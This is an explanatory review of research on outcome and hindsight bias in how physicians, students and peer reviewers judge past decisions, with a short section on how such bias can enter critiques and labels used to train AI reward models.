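# Outcome bias and hindsight bias in expert critiques of decisions

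## What outcome bias and hindsight bias are, and how they are measured

Outcome bias and hindsight bias are errors people make when they judge a past decision knowing how it turned out. Psychologists have measured both for decades, mostly by asking people to read short cases. These errors matter wherever one person reviews another's decision after the fact, as medical reviewers, judges and auditors do, and as experts do when they grade the work of AI systems.

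A 50-year-old man comes to an emergency department with chest pain. The physician takes a history, finds nothing abnormal on the electrocardiogram or in the blood tests, and estimates a 1 in 200 chance of a heart attack in the coming weeks. She sends him home with advice to come back if the pain returns. In one version of this case the man recovers, and in another he dies four days later. Decision quality means how good a decision was given what the decision maker knew or could have known at the time. It is the same in both versions because the physician knew and did the same things.

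Outcome knowledge is whatever a reviewer has heard about how the case ended. Suppose one reviewer reads the version of the file in which the patient recovers and rates the care 4 out of 5, while another reads the version in which the patient dies and rates it 2. This difference in ratings is an outcome effect, whether or not it is justified. Now suppose the second reviewer estimates that, on the evening of the discharge, the chance of a heart attack was one in twenty, and would have given a lower estimate without knowing about the death. This is hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know an outcome to overestimate how likely or foreseeable it was.

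Knowing the outcome can change a reviewer's rating of a decision without biasing it. If the reviewer cannot see everything that the physician saw, a death may be fair evidence that the physician missed something. Outcome bias is therefore an outcome effect larger than the evidence in the outcome warrants, and reverse outcome bias is one smaller than it warrants. An experiment meant to show outcome bias has to ensure that the outcome provides no evidence about the quality of the decision.

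The two biases can work together. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, described two routes by which an outcome can affect a rating. Suppose a physician discharges a patient whose risk of death is one in two hundred, and the patient dies. On the indirect route, the death raises the reviewer's estimate of the risk to one in twenty, which makes the discharge look reckless. On the direct route, the reviewer accepts the figure of one in two hundred but still rates the physician lower because the patient died. Either route can produce a low rating, so experimenters who want to study the direct route have to hold the probability fixed.

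### Matched vignettes

Both biases are hard to detect in real case files. Patients who die were often sicker to begin with, and some of them did get worse care, so reviewers may be right to rate fatal cases lower. To avoid this problem, researchers use matched vignettes, which are written cases that differ only in the stated outcome, and give them to different reviewers at random. PSNet, a US government library on patient safety, describes one such set in anesthesiology. The researchers took 21 case abstracts and wrote a second version of each, changing a mild, reversible injury to a severe, irreversible one or the reverse.

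Random assignment puts harsh reviewers, lenient ones and those biased against early discharge in both groups in roughly equal numbers. Since the two texts are identical up to the last line, only the ending or chance can explain a gap between the groups' average ratings, and a large enough sample makes chance an unlikely explanation. Some experimenters instead give every reader both endings. This requires fewer people, but readers notice the manipulation, and many repeat their earlier answer to be consistent.

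With two groups an experimenter learns the size of the gap and nothing about its source. A third group, which reads the case with no ending at all, divides it. If $R_{good}$, $R_{none}$ and $R_{bad}$ are the three average ratings, then

$$R_{good} - R_{bad} = (R_{good} - R_{none}) + (R_{none} - R_{bad}).$$

If reviewers rate a decision 4.0 after a good outcome, 2.5 after a bad one and 3.8 when they are told no outcome, almost all of the 1.5-point gap comes from reviewers marking the decision down after a bad result. If the group told no outcome had instead rated it 2.7, most of the gap would come from reviewers giving credit for good luck, and the favorable reviews would be the suspect ones. *The presence of outcome bias in emergency physician retrospective judgments* (2011) is one study with such a group. Its participants read six cases with either no outcomes or a mix of good and bad ones.

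### Fischhoff's experiments on hindsight

Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes the experiments that established hindsight bias as a subject of research. Students at two Israeli universities read passages of about 150 words about events they were unlikely to know: a war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814, a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967, and the cases of two patients in psychotherapy. Each passage came with four possible outcomes. The "Before" group read only the passage. Each of four "After" groups also read a final sentence that reported a different outcome as true, so three of the four groups read a false ending. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome was in light of the passage, with the four estimates adding up to 100%, and rated how much each fact in the passage had mattered on a seven-point scale.

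English-speaking students who read no ending gave a British victory an average probability of 33.8%, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57.2%. A false report of a Gurka victory also raised the average estimate for that outcome, from 21.3% to 38.4%. Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment, which gave 24 such comparisons. In all 24, people who read that an outcome had happened rated it more likely than people who read no ending. The increase averaged 10.8 percentage points and ranged from 3.6 to 23.4.

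Percentage points understate changes in the judged probability of rare events, so Fischhoff also worked in odds. For the British victory, the odds rose from about 0.51 (33.8 to 66.2) to about 1.34 (57.2 to 42.8), a factor of 2.6. The factor averaged 1.96 over the 24 comparisons and tended to be larger when the outcome had seemed less likely beforehand. Only 2.1% of readers in the After groups gave the reported outcome a probability of 100%.

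The ending also changed which facts students thought important. One sentence in the passage on Nepal said that the British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". In one version of the experiment, students rated the sentence's relevance at 4.28 out of 7 if they had read no ending, 5.78 if they had read that the British won, and 4.11 if they had read that the Gurkas won. This finding matters more for written reviews than the shift in probability does, because a reviewer who explains a verdict has to choose which facts to cite.

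Fischhoff conceded that the first experiment could not prove an error. Someone who learns that the Gurkas won may have learned something real about mountain warfare, and nobody knows the correct probability of a single event in 1814. The second experiment therefore asked a question with a checkable answer. Eighty students read passages with endings and had to "answer as you would have had you not known what happened". If they could do this, their estimates would match those of the Before group. But in 13 of 16 comparisons they still gave the reported outcome a higher probability, and the average shift was 9.2 points, not significantly smaller than the original 10.8. In a third experiment, 94 students guessed how other students, who did not know the ending, had answered. Those who had read an ending credited these students with foresight too, by 8.7 points on average.

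Fischhoff interpreted his results to mean that people are largely unaware of how outcome knowledge affects them, though the second experiment leaves open whether they fail to notice the effect or notice it and cannot undo it. His preferred explanation was assimilation, in which readers who learn the ending immediately fit it together with the rest of the passage and can no longer return to their earlier, more uncertain understanding. In the third experiment, participants who knew an ending gave more reasons for their estimates than those who did not, but Fischhoff could not interpret the content of those reasons.

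Attempts to replicate the second experiment have had mixed results. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, ran it with 890 participants and found the bias. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online register of replications, gives the size of that effect as 0.60 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*). Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians, and only a small effect (*d* = 0.12) when they pooled all their comparisons. The register lists a second failure, from 2024, but its abstract reports the null result in nearly the same words as Seda and colleagues, so the two may well use the same sample. The wider literature is less divided. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff's look back at his 1975 paper, reports that later studies found the bias in a wide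 variety of experimental and real-world settings. The Brazilian result casts more doubt on the size of the effect in Fischhoff's own task, which used remote events and neutral endings, than on its existence.

### Baron and Hershey's five studies

Fischhoff had measured probability estimates. Baron and Hershey tested whether the outcome changes how people judge a decision even when the probabilities are held fixed. In their best-known case, a 55-year-old man has a heart condition that causes chest pain and has forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. In one version the operation succeeds, and in the other the man dies. Participants had the same figures as the physician, so they could learn nothing more from the outcome about the risk the physician took.

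Twenty undergraduates at the University of Pennsylvania rated 15 medical decisions of this sort on a scale from 3 ("clearly correct, and the opposite decision would be inexcusable") to −3 ("incorrect and inexcusable"). They were reminded to judge the thinking behind each decision. Their average rating of the physician's choice of bypass surgery was 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the matched pairs, ratings averaged 0.70 points higher when the decision turned out well. Students rated the successful version higher in 44.3% of pairs and the failed version higher in 9.3%. They rated the two versions equally in the rest, partly because they saw both and remembered their earlier answers.

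Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no and one was unsure, but the seven still showed a significant bias. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcomes, yet they rated successful decisions 0.43, 0.29, 1.43 and 0.71 points higher than failed ones.

The next three experiments tested possible explanations. In the second, 41 students also rated the importance of each argument for and against the decision, to test whether a death draws attention to the arguments against operating. The ratings supported this hypothesis for physicians' decisions to operate, but not for patients' decisions or decisions about diagnostic tests, and Baron and Hershey could not explain the difference. The third experiment used gambles for money because readers may suspect that a physician knows more than the text states, but a fair roulette wheel involves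 no hidden information. Forty students rated, among other cases, a man who turned down a sure $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, he got 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. People who declined a gamble also got higher ratings when they would have lost it.

Students might still have taken "a bad decision" to mean one that ended badly. The fourth experiment therefore used only ratings from students who said that outcomes should not count for the judgment in question. These students also predicted the physician's future competence, after being told explicitly that somebody else would perform the surgery. Success still raised the rating of the decision by 2.90 points on the 60-point scale and the predicted competence by 3.41 points on a 100-point scale. These effects are small, but they contradict the students' own stated view that outcomes should not count.

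In their fifth experiment, Baron and Hershey gave each of 111 students only one ending, in a setting where outcome bias would favor the worse choice. The students imagined a classmate who draws cards for both of them, with $20 each for a red one. The classmate draws first from a "mystery deck" of unknown composition and then switches to an ordinary deck, half red and half black. Switching is a better choice after a black card than after a red one, because a red card suggests that the mystery deck holds more red cards and gives some reason to stay with it. When the classmate won both times, 13 students became more willing to let this person decide for them again and one became less willing. When the classmate lost both times, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

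### The replication of 2023

Twenty undergraduates are a small sample for a finding that so much later work relies on. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart-surgery part of the first experiment with 692 people recruited online, after preregistering their hypotheses and analysis. Each participant read only one version, in which either the physician or the patient made the decision and the surgery either succeeded or failed.

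| Decision maker | Mean rating after success | Mean rating after failure | Cohen's *d* (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.10 (0.94 to 1.26) |
| Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.77 (0.62 to 0.93) |

The same group calculated the original effects for these cases as 0.53 for the physician and 0.21 for the patient. The comparison is rough because the 1988 students saw both outcomes and could keep their ratings consistent. Before rating anything, the 2023 participants also had to answer a question about whether the operation had succeeded, which may have drawn their attention to the outcome.

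The two groups also differed on whether outcomes should count. Nearly all the Pennsylvania students who were asked said they should not. Only 44 of the online participants agreed, and the average online rating for whether outcomes should count was above 4 on a five-point scale. Most online participants may therefore have been applying a standard they believed in, rather than failing to follow one. But their answers may also be partly justification after the fact, because they gave them after rating the decision, and those who had read about a success thought outcomes mattered more than did those who had read about a failure. The 44 who said outcomes should not count still rated the successful decision higher, 1.71 against 0.96 (*d* = 0.64), though the estimate is imprecise with so few people. Whatever standard they held, all the participants had been told that the risk was 8%.

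Aiyer and colleagues point out that neither study had a group that wasn't told the outcome. The large gap in the studies' results could therefore come from blame after the death, credit after the recovery, or both.

### From critique to reward model

Experimenters like numerical ratings because they are easy to average. Reviewers at work more often write critiques, which explain what someone did well or badly in a decision and why. AI developers use critiques as training material. An expert reads a decision, such as a discharge plan drafted by a language model for the man with chest pain, and writes down what was wrong with it. The expert, a second worker or another model then turns the text into a form that a computer can learn from. This may be a score, a choice between two plans, or an error annotation, a label marking a decision or one step of it as mistaken.

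Engineers next fit a reward model to these judgments, that is, a model that learns to score outputs as the reviewers would, and whose scores then serve to train another model. With choices between pairs, a common method gives each plan a score $r$ and sets the probability that a reviewer prefers plan A to plan B at

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}.$$

A reviewer is equally likely to choose either of two plans with equal scores, and has about an 88% chance of choosing a plan that leads by two points. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices that reviewers made. The language model then drafts new plans, the reward model scores them, and further training makes the language model more likely to produce high-scoring plans.

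This kind of reward model gives the whole plan one score. A process reward model scores each step of the reasoning, so annotators have to identify whether the mistake was in the history, the reading of the electrocardiogram, the choice of blood tests, the discharge or the advice to return. Fischhoff's relevance ratings suggest that annotators who know of the death may choose a different step from those who don't. Unless developers record what each annotator knew, they can't tell from the training data which labels were made with knowledge of the death.

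## How outcome knowledge changes physicians' ratings of care

In studies of anesthesiologists, emergency physicians and general practitioners, physicians who read of a worse outcome gave the same care a lower rating in most of the cases used. They did so even though they know far more medicine than most of the students Baron and Hershey tested or the online participants in the 2023 replication, which might have helped them judge the care from the record alone. The size of the drop depended heavily on how good the care was.

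### Anesthesiologists and the closed-claims database

The experiment on anesthesiologists began as a check on the Closed Claims Project, a database of closed malpractice claims. The American Society of Anesthesiologists set up the project in 1984, according to OpenAnesthesia's *ASA Closed Claims*, to look for ways to make anesthesia safer. An insurer closes a claim's file when it settles the claim or the claimant gives up. The project's reviewers read each file and judge what went wrong and whether the care was substandard. They can hardly avoid knowing about the injury, because the claim is about it.

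Frederick Cheney, one of the project's leaders, later told an international meeting why his team had tested its own reviewers. According to Cooper's *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies*, the project relied on reviewers to identify the causes of injuries, assess how much substandard care had contributed, and work out how to reduce the risk. If reviewers judged care more harshly when injuries were severe, the database would exaggerate the role of poor care in those cases.

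Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, asked 112 practicing anesthesiologists to review 21 vignettes covering eight recognized classes of anesthetic complication. Each vignette had two matched versions, one with the patient's real injury and one that changed it from temporary to permanent or the reverse. Each reviewer saw only one version of each vignette and did not know the purpose of the study. The reviewers rated the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge, using their own sense of reasonable and prudent practice.

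The share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points when a permanent injury replaced a temporary one, and rose by 28 points when a temporary injury replaced a permanent one. Switching the injuries in both directions helped the team separate the effect of severity from any reaction to an invented ending that fit the case badly. Reviewers were harsher on the version with the permanent injury whether that injury was real or invented.

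The effect was statistically significant in 15 of the 21 pairs. If the injury had made no difference, chance would have produced about one significant result. The other six pairs are weak evidence that reviewers sometimes ignored the injury. If the 112 reviewers split evenly, about 56 read each version, and a gap of 15 points could easily fail to reach significance in groups of that size.

Some summaries misstate the main result. PSNet says care with a severe outcome is "approximately 30% more likely" to be rated substandard, which is a much smaller change than 30 percentage points. If 20% of reviewers called the care substandard after a temporary injury, a 30% increase would bring that to 26%, while a 30-point increase would bring it to 50%.

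The share of "less than appropriate" ratings may have changed more than the share of "appropriate" ones, because reviewers could also rate care "impossible to judge." In their review of the legal and medical literature, *Hindsight bias and outcome bias in the social construction of medical negligence*, Hugh and Dekker report that Caplan's reviewers were more willing to judge the care when the injury was severe. The three shares add up to 100%, so if a severe injury reduced both the "appropriate" and "impossible to judge" shares, the "less than appropriate" share must have risen by more than the "appropriate" share fell.

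Every patient in these cases suffered some harm, and every reviewer knew about it. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the difference in ratings came from harshness when the injury was permanent and how much came from leniency when it was temporary.

### British clinicians and three discharged patients

Hospitals review their own care, often at meetings where clinicians discuss recent deaths. Banham-Hall and Stevens (2019), in *Hindsight bias critically impacts on clinicians’ assessment of care quality*, imitated such a meeting and invited 93 clinicians to score the care in three cases from 1 to 5. In each case a hospital had sent a patient home, and the ending was randomised so that the patient either recovered fully or died shortly afterwards. The experiment measured an outcome effect rather than the hindsight bias named in the title, because the clinicians rated the quality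 of care and did not estimate probabilities.

Clinicians rated the care of a patient with a swollen leg as good if the patient recovered and poor if the patient died the next day (*p* < 0.00001). They rated the care of a patient with a headache as adequate after a recovery and poor after a death (*p* = 0.0003). In the remaining case, a patient with chest pain, the outcome made no significant difference. Knowing the outcome influenced senior clinicians as much as junior ones.

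Banham-Hall and Stevens concluded that reviewers who know a patient survived may overlook errors they could have learned from. They also concluded that, because British hospitals have a legal duty to be open with patients and families about errors in care, some families will hear that a mistake killed their relative when it didn't.

Simon Carley described the paper's weaknesses in *Hindsight bias in Emergency Medicine*, a St Emlyn's blog post for emergency physicians. The sample was small and apparently came from a single institution, and it was unclear how the researchers had recruited participants. They also showed everyone the cases in the same order. These are reasons to distrust the exact size of the effect, but random assignment makes it hard to attribute a gap as large as the one in the swollen leg case to anything but the outcome.

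### Blame for bad outcomes and credit for good ones

Unlike these two experiments, *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit* (Plaum, Visser and colleagues, 2024) included a group that was not told the patient's outcome. The participants were 191 Dutch physicians, mostly emergency physicians, with some general practitioners. Each read four cases and was randomly told that the patient had done well, that the patient had done badly, or nothing about the outcome. The invitation did not reveal what the study was about.

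The cases came from an earlier American study by Gupta, Schriger and Tabas, *The presence of outcome bias in emergency physician retrospective judgments*, whose six scenarios ranged from poor to outstanding care. Plaum's team chose four of them to cover a range of quality, translated them and adapted them to Dutch guidelines. The four described excellent care for a headache, good care for abdominal pain, below-average care for an injury and poor care for chest pain. The physicians rated each case on a six-point scale and answered yes or no to whether the care was adequate.

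The ending made a significant difference in three of the four cases, but not in the headache case (*p* = 0.60). The table gives the percentage of physicians who called the care adequate, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Case (intended quality of care) | Bad outcome | No outcome | Good outcome | Drop after bad outcome | Rise after good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain (good) | 44% (33–57) | 84% (73–91) | 88% (78–94) | 40 points | 4 points |
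| Trauma (below average) | 9% (4–19) | 31% (21–43) | 43% (31–56) | 22 points | 12 points |
| Chest pain (poor) | 5% (2–13) | 8% (4–18) | 24% (15–37) | 3 points | 16 points |

Knowing the outcome changed ratings of good care almost entirely by lowering them after a bad outcome, and ratings of poor care mostly by raising them after a good one. In the abdominal pain case, where the care was good, a bad outcome nearly halved the share of physicians who found the care adequate, compared with those who read no ending, while a recovery made little difference. In the chest pain case, where the care was poor, a good outcome tripled the share who found the treatment acceptable, and a bad outcome hardly lowered it. The trauma case fell between these two.

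Part of this pattern comes from the limits of percentages. If 84% of physicians already find the care adequate, a good outcome can add at most 16 points, and if only 8% do, a bad outcome can subtract at most 8. Odds don't have these limits, so we can use them to check the pattern. In the abdominal pain case, a bad outcome divided the odds of an "adequate" rating by about 6.7, and a good outcome multiplied them by 1.4. In the trauma case, the factors were 4.5 and 1.7. In the chest pain case, they were 1.7 and 3.6, so the reversal remains, with the good outcome having the larger effect. This reversal is less certain than it looks, though, because each group had about 64 physicians, so 5% and 8% are roughly three and five people.

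In an earlier study, Gupta and colleagues gave 587 emergency physicians all six scenarios. For every scenario, ratings were highest after a good outcome and lowest after a bad one. But compared with ratings given when no outcome was stated, a good outcome raised ratings more than a bad outcome lowered them, so on these figures outcome knowledge makes reviewers too generous more than it makes them too harsh. In the three Dutch cases that showed an effect, by contrast, ratings fell by an average of about 22 points after a bad outcome and rose by about 11 after a good one.

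The studies' different measures may explain much of their disagreement. Gupta's physicians rated care on a scale from 0 to 100 as well as in five categories. A physician who raises her rating from 70 to 85 on learning that the patient recovered has given extra credit, but if she already thought 70 was adequate, her answer to a yes-or-no question won't change. The Dutch percentages would therefore miss much of the credit that physicians gave to good care. Other differences, such as the two scenarios the American physicians rated and Plaum left out, could also contribute. Neither result supports a general rule about whether reviewers err toward blame or toward credit.

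The two studies agree better on where the effect is largest. Gupta and colleagues found that the outcome moved ratings by about one category, for example from good to average, when care was of intermediate quality, and by less when it was clearly good or clearly bad. In the Dutch data, the whole gap between ratings for good and bad outcomes was 44 points for good care, 34 for below-average care and 19 for poor care, with no significant gap for excellent care. This is probably because clear cases leave little to interpret. A reviewer who is unsure whether a patient needed a scan can take the perforated appendix that followed as proof that the scan was needed. However, because the two teams used the same scenarios, the Dutch study shows that the effect holds for other physicians but is much weaker evidence that it holds for other cases.

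The patient's complaint seems to matter little. Banham-Hall and Stevens found an effect for a headache and none for chest pain, and Plaum and colleagues found the reverse. The headache case in the Dutch study by Plaum and colleagues described excellent care and a small risk, while the British clinicians in Banham-Hall and Stevens's study rated the headache patient's care as only adequate even when the patient recovered.

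### Estimates of the risk

The Dutch physicians also estimated how likely a bad outcome had been, which gives a separate measure of hindsight bias. Their average estimates follow.

| Case | Told of bad outcome | Told no outcome | Told of good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headache | 8.0% | 6.6% | 7.4% |
| Abdominal pain | 32.4% | 14.9% | 20.0% |
| Trauma | 43.5% | 32.1% | 31.5% |
| Chest pain | 62.2% | 49.2% | 38.2% |

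A bad outcome more than doubled the estimated risk for the patient with abdominal pain. It raised the estimated odds by a factor of 2.7 for abdominal pain, 1.6 for trauma and 1.7 for chest pain. The average factor for Fischhoff's students was 1.96, so medical training did not obviously make the Dutch physicians less prone to the bias. For the headache, the three estimates did not differ significantly. Plaum and colleagues suggest that physicians recognized the bad outcome in that case as rare whichever ending they read, and that this may be why the ratings of care did not change either.

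Good outcomes had a less consistent effect. The chest pain case was the only one in which physicians who knew the patient had recovered gave a clearly lower estimate than those who did not know the outcome. In the abdominal pain case, physicians who knew of the recovery gave a somewhat higher estimate, though the confidence intervals overlap.

In the three cases where ratings fell, estimates of risk rose, which fits Baron and Hershey's indirect route, where the outcome changes the estimated risk and the estimated risk changes the rating. But a bad outcome raised the estimated risk by similar amounts in the chest pain and trauma cases (13 and 11 points), while the share of "adequate" verdicts fell by three points for chest pain and 22 for trauma. The low initial share of "adequate" verdicts for chest pain accounts for part of this difference. To separate the indirect route from the direct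 one, the researchers would have had to state the risk in the case descriptions.

### Experience and individual reviewers

There is little evidence that a hospital could avoid the problem by choosing its reviewers well. Seniority made no difference among the British clinicians, and Gupta and colleagues found no sign that a few especially biased individuals were responsible for their result.

Plaum and colleagues also report that clinical experience did not affect the bias, and two-thirds of their participants had at least ten years of it. But as they describe their analysis, they tested only whether experienced physicians gave higher or lower ratings overall. Experienced physicians could give the same average ratings as beginners and still be less influenced by the outcome, which this test would miss. Practice at reviewing might also reduce the bias more than practice at treating patients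 does. The Dutch team couldn't test this because only one of its 191 participants had served as an expert for a disciplinary committee.

### A survey in which the outcome hardly mattered

One study of malpractice cases points the other way. Arthur Hartz of the University of Iowa and his colleagues wanted to know whether courts could use surveys of ordinary physicians to establish what normal practice was. They sent written cases to randomly selected physicians in Iowa and asked whether the patient should have gone to a specialist. Relias Media's *Physician surveys could be used in malpractice cases* describes the design, which used seven cases: three closed ones, three variations on two of those, and one still active. In all of them the physician had missed the correct diagnosis or failed to refer the patient.

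The share of physicians who favored a referral barely changed with the patient's outcome but changed substantially with the patient's symptoms, so the physicians were reading the cases with care. They were not simply reluctant to criticize either, since 47%, 78% and 88% of the primary care physicians would have made a different decision from the defendant in the three closed cases.

This result deserves some weight because the physicians came from a random sample and the cases from real disputes. But it rests on few comparisons, because the three variations had to cover changes in both outcome and symptoms. The physicians also read quotations from the expert witnesses on each side, so they knew the case was in dispute and had read the main arguments, whichever outcome they were given.

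The question physicians were asked may matter most. Caplan's reviewers had to decide whether care was appropriate, so each had to choose a standard. Hartz's physicians had to say whether a particular patient needed a referral, a decision they make regularly in their own work. Knowing the outcome may influence physicians less when they answer a specific question about what to do than when they grade care. No experiment described here put both questions to the same physicians about the same cases, so this is a guess.

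### Disagreement between reviewers

Reviewers disagree widely even when they all read the same outcome. Carley noticed that each of the three British cases received every possible score, from very poor to excellent. The Iowa survey found the same problem among expert witnesses. In each case, at least 65% of the primary care physicians disagreed with one of the experts.

For *Peer reviewer agreement for major anesthetic mishaps* (1988), 42 anesthesiologists reviewed 48 reports from a national database. They agreed more than would be expected by chance (*p* < 0.0001) on whether the care was appropriate, whether someone had made an error and whether better monitoring would have helped. But with enough reviews, even slight agreement will pass this test.

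Cheney's team had pairs of reviewers read the same claims independently. Cooper reports that agreement about the appropriateness of care was fair to good across all claims but only slight where the injury was temporary. Agreement was fair to good for permanent injuries, perhaps because reviewers tend to judge care inappropriate whenever the injury is permanent. Two reviewers who react to the same brain damage will often reach the same verdict, even if neither has assessed the care accurately. High agreement among reviewers who know the outcome is therefore not evidence that they are free of outcome bias.

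Cheney thought the disagreement exposed a basic weakness in the American legal system, which depends heavily on individual expert witnesses. He wanted practice guidelines instead, though he recognized they would be expensive to write. At the same meeting, John Lunn described a British inquiry into deaths after surgery that had stopped looking for the "causes" of anesthetic deaths because reviewers' judgments varied too much.

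Ordinary disagreement and the outcome effect call for different remedies. Suppose reviewer $i$ gives the rating

$$R_i = q + b + e_i,$$

where $q$ is the average rating that reviewers would give without knowing the outcome, $b$ is the average change that the outcome causes, and $e_i$ is how far this reviewer departs from the others. If the departures are independent and have a standard deviation of one point, the average of 25 reviewers will typically be off by only a fifth of a point because of them. But if all 25 know that the patient died, and this knowledge lowers ratings by one point on average, their combined rating will still be about one point too low compared with that of reviewers who don't know. A larger panel reduces disagreement and leaves the outcome effect as it was.

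### Limits of written cases

All these physicians read a short text and gave an opinion that had no consequences for anyone. Plaum and colleagues think real reviews may be more biased. A full medical record contains many details, such as slight irregularities on an electrocardiogram, that meant little at the time but look like warnings to someone searching for the cause of a heart attack. A fuller record could also reduce the effect, since it would give the reviewer more information about the care and leave less to infer from the outcome. Their experiment did not include longer versions of the cases, so it could not show which of these possibilities is right.

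Low participation is another weakness. The Dutch team invited all 767 of the country's emergency physicians and about 100 general practitioners, and 191 took part. Random assignment makes the comparison between endings fair within this group, but the group may not be typical. The physicians also answered alone, whereas hospital reviewers often discuss a case before reaching a verdict.

In practice, hospitals and courts mostly examine care that ended badly, and Hugh and Dekker note that it is difficult to hide the outcome from an expert witness. Most real reviews therefore resemble the bad-outcome cases in the Dutch table, where over half of the physicians rejected care that was meant to be good. Poor care that ended well rarely gets reviewed. Plaum and colleagues recommend examining cases whatever their outcome, but this would expose reviewers to the opposite error. Nearly a quarter of the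 physicians who knew that the patient with chest pain had done well accepted care that was meant to be poor.

It is also uncertain how much of the effect is outcome bias. The reviewers did not know that the researchers had assigned the endings at random, so some may reasonably have taken a severe injury as a sign of something the summary left out.

Knowing the outcome can also change a reviewer's reasons, which a rating on a scale leaves out. In *Is bias in the eye of the beholder* (2016), Zwaan, Monteiro and Sherbino asked physicians to look for cognitive biases in eight ambiguous cases. The physicians reported twice as many biases when the ending implied a wrong diagnosis.

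## How outcome knowledge changes the errors critics find and write down

Reviewers who know that a case ended badly list more errors in the same reasoning and write more criticism of it. Very little of what they write mentions the outcome.

### Counting biases in a diagnosis

Zwaan and colleagues picked participants who should have been good at finding errors, generalist physicians who belonged to the Society to Improve Diagnosis in Medicine. If cognitive biases are a main cause of misdiagnosis, as many writers on medical error believe, physicians who know the common ones should recognize them consistently. For each of the eight cases, the 37 physicians chose from a list the biases they thought were present. One bias that often appears in such reviews is anchoring, or keeping a first impression despite later evidence against it.

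The physicians reported an average of 1.75 biases when the ending implied a correct diagnosis and 3.45 when it implied a wrong one. Zwaan and colleagues found that the increase was spread across the biases, with physicians reporting individual biases 73% to 125% more often when the ending implied a wrong diagnosis.

They also disagreed about which biases were present. Researchers usually measure this kind of agreement with a statistic called kappa,

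$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of judgments on which reviewers agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Zwaan and colleagues obtained values from 0.000 to 0.044. Suppose two physicians each report anchoring in 30% of cases. By chance they would agree 58% of the time, and a kappa of 0.044 raises that to about 60%. A physician whose diagnosis turned out wrong could therefore expect about twice as many entries on the list, but which entries they were would depend on who did the reviewing.

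Hospitals compile such lists from real cases too. In *A Cognitive Autopsy Approach Towards Explaining Diagnostic Failure*, Croskerry and Campbell (2021) analyzed 30 serious misdiagnoses from two emergency departments. The departments' clinical chiefs reviewed each case with the physician involved, who had to agree to a long guided reflection on his or her thinking at the time. The reviews found 168 reports of bias, an average of five or six per case, but definite gaps in medical knowledge in only five cases. Croskerry and Campbell concluded that biases cause far more diagnostic failures than lack of knowledge does.

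All 30 cases were failures, so nobody knows how many biases the same chiefs would have found in 30 correct diagnoses. Zwaan's physicians found nearly two per case even when the diagnosis was correct. Croskerry and Campbell called every bias they reported "probable", because biases leave no tangible proof. They also distinguished hindsight from hindsight bias, arguing that people learn from experience by looking back and that a knowledgeable and objective reviewer may do so with little distortion. They may be right, but Zwaan's physicians were knowledgeable and still reported twice as many biases after a wrong diagnosis. The better defense of the Canadian reviews is that the interviews gave the chiefs evidence about the physician's thinking that no written vignette contains, although the physicians they interviewed also knew how their cases had ended.

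Some of the labels may be hard to apply without knowing the outcome. Premature closure, which Croskerry and Campbell reported 10 times, means that a clinician stopped looking for a diagnosis before gathering the critical facts. In *The stories the data can tell* (2026), Geoff Norman, one of Zwaan's co-authors, regards the term as a convenient name for how someone arrived at a wrong diagnosis. He bases this view on an experiment he discusses, and adds that attempts to show that reviewers agree on specific biases have failed. If he is right, a physician who stops early has closed prematurely only if the diagnosis is wrong, and would otherwise be called efficient.

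In *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) measured how long students spent on each case. Students who met a misleading clue early spent less time on the case, and Norman reports that only 11% of them reached the correct diagnosis, against 27% of students who saw no such clue. Al Essa and colleagues argue that this method lets researchers observe premature closure directly, whereas much of the earlier literature assumed it. A reviewer working from a finished case file rarely has comparable evidence.

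### Invented and overlooked errors

We can't tell from Zwaan's two averages, 1.75 and 3.45, which group of reviews was closer to the truth. Physicians who knew the diagnosis was wrong may have reported biases that weren't there, or those who thought it was right may have missed real ones. A bad outcome should encourage critics to report faults that the decision did not contain (invented errors), and a good outcome should encourage them to leave out real faults (overlooked errors). Either effect would produce the same gap between the averages.

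To distinguish them, an experimenter has to know in advance where the errors are. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a summary from an association of science editors, describes a trial of peer review at two orthopedic journals in which Emerson and her colleagues planted errors in a fabricated manuscript about a clinical trial. Each of 210 reviewers received one of two versions, which differed only in whether the treatment had worked. Reviewers found an average of 0.85 planted errors when the treatment made no difference and 0.41 when it worked. They also rated the identical methods higher when the result was positive.

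The planted errors were real and appeared in both versions, so the reviewers who saw the positive result, and found fewer errors, missed real ones. A successful trial differs from a patient's recovery, but in both cases someone assesses a method while knowing its result. Because every reviewer saw either a positive or a negative result, the experiment can't show whether the positive one made reviewers less careful or the negative one made them search harder. Counting planted errors also doesn't measure how many other errors the reviewers invented.

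Invented errors have had less direct study. *When common cognitive biases impact debriefing conversations*, a review of how instructors discuss simulated emergencies with trainees, warns that an instructor who has run the same scenario many times may offer "unfounded causes" for how it ended. This plausibly describes an invented error, but the review does not measure it. *The challenges in defining and measuring diagnostic error* notes that reviewers decide whether a diagnostic error occurred only afterward, when they are likely to overestimate how probable the correct diagnosis had seemed. This bias can therefore distort counts of diagnostic errors as well as the individual reviews they are based on.

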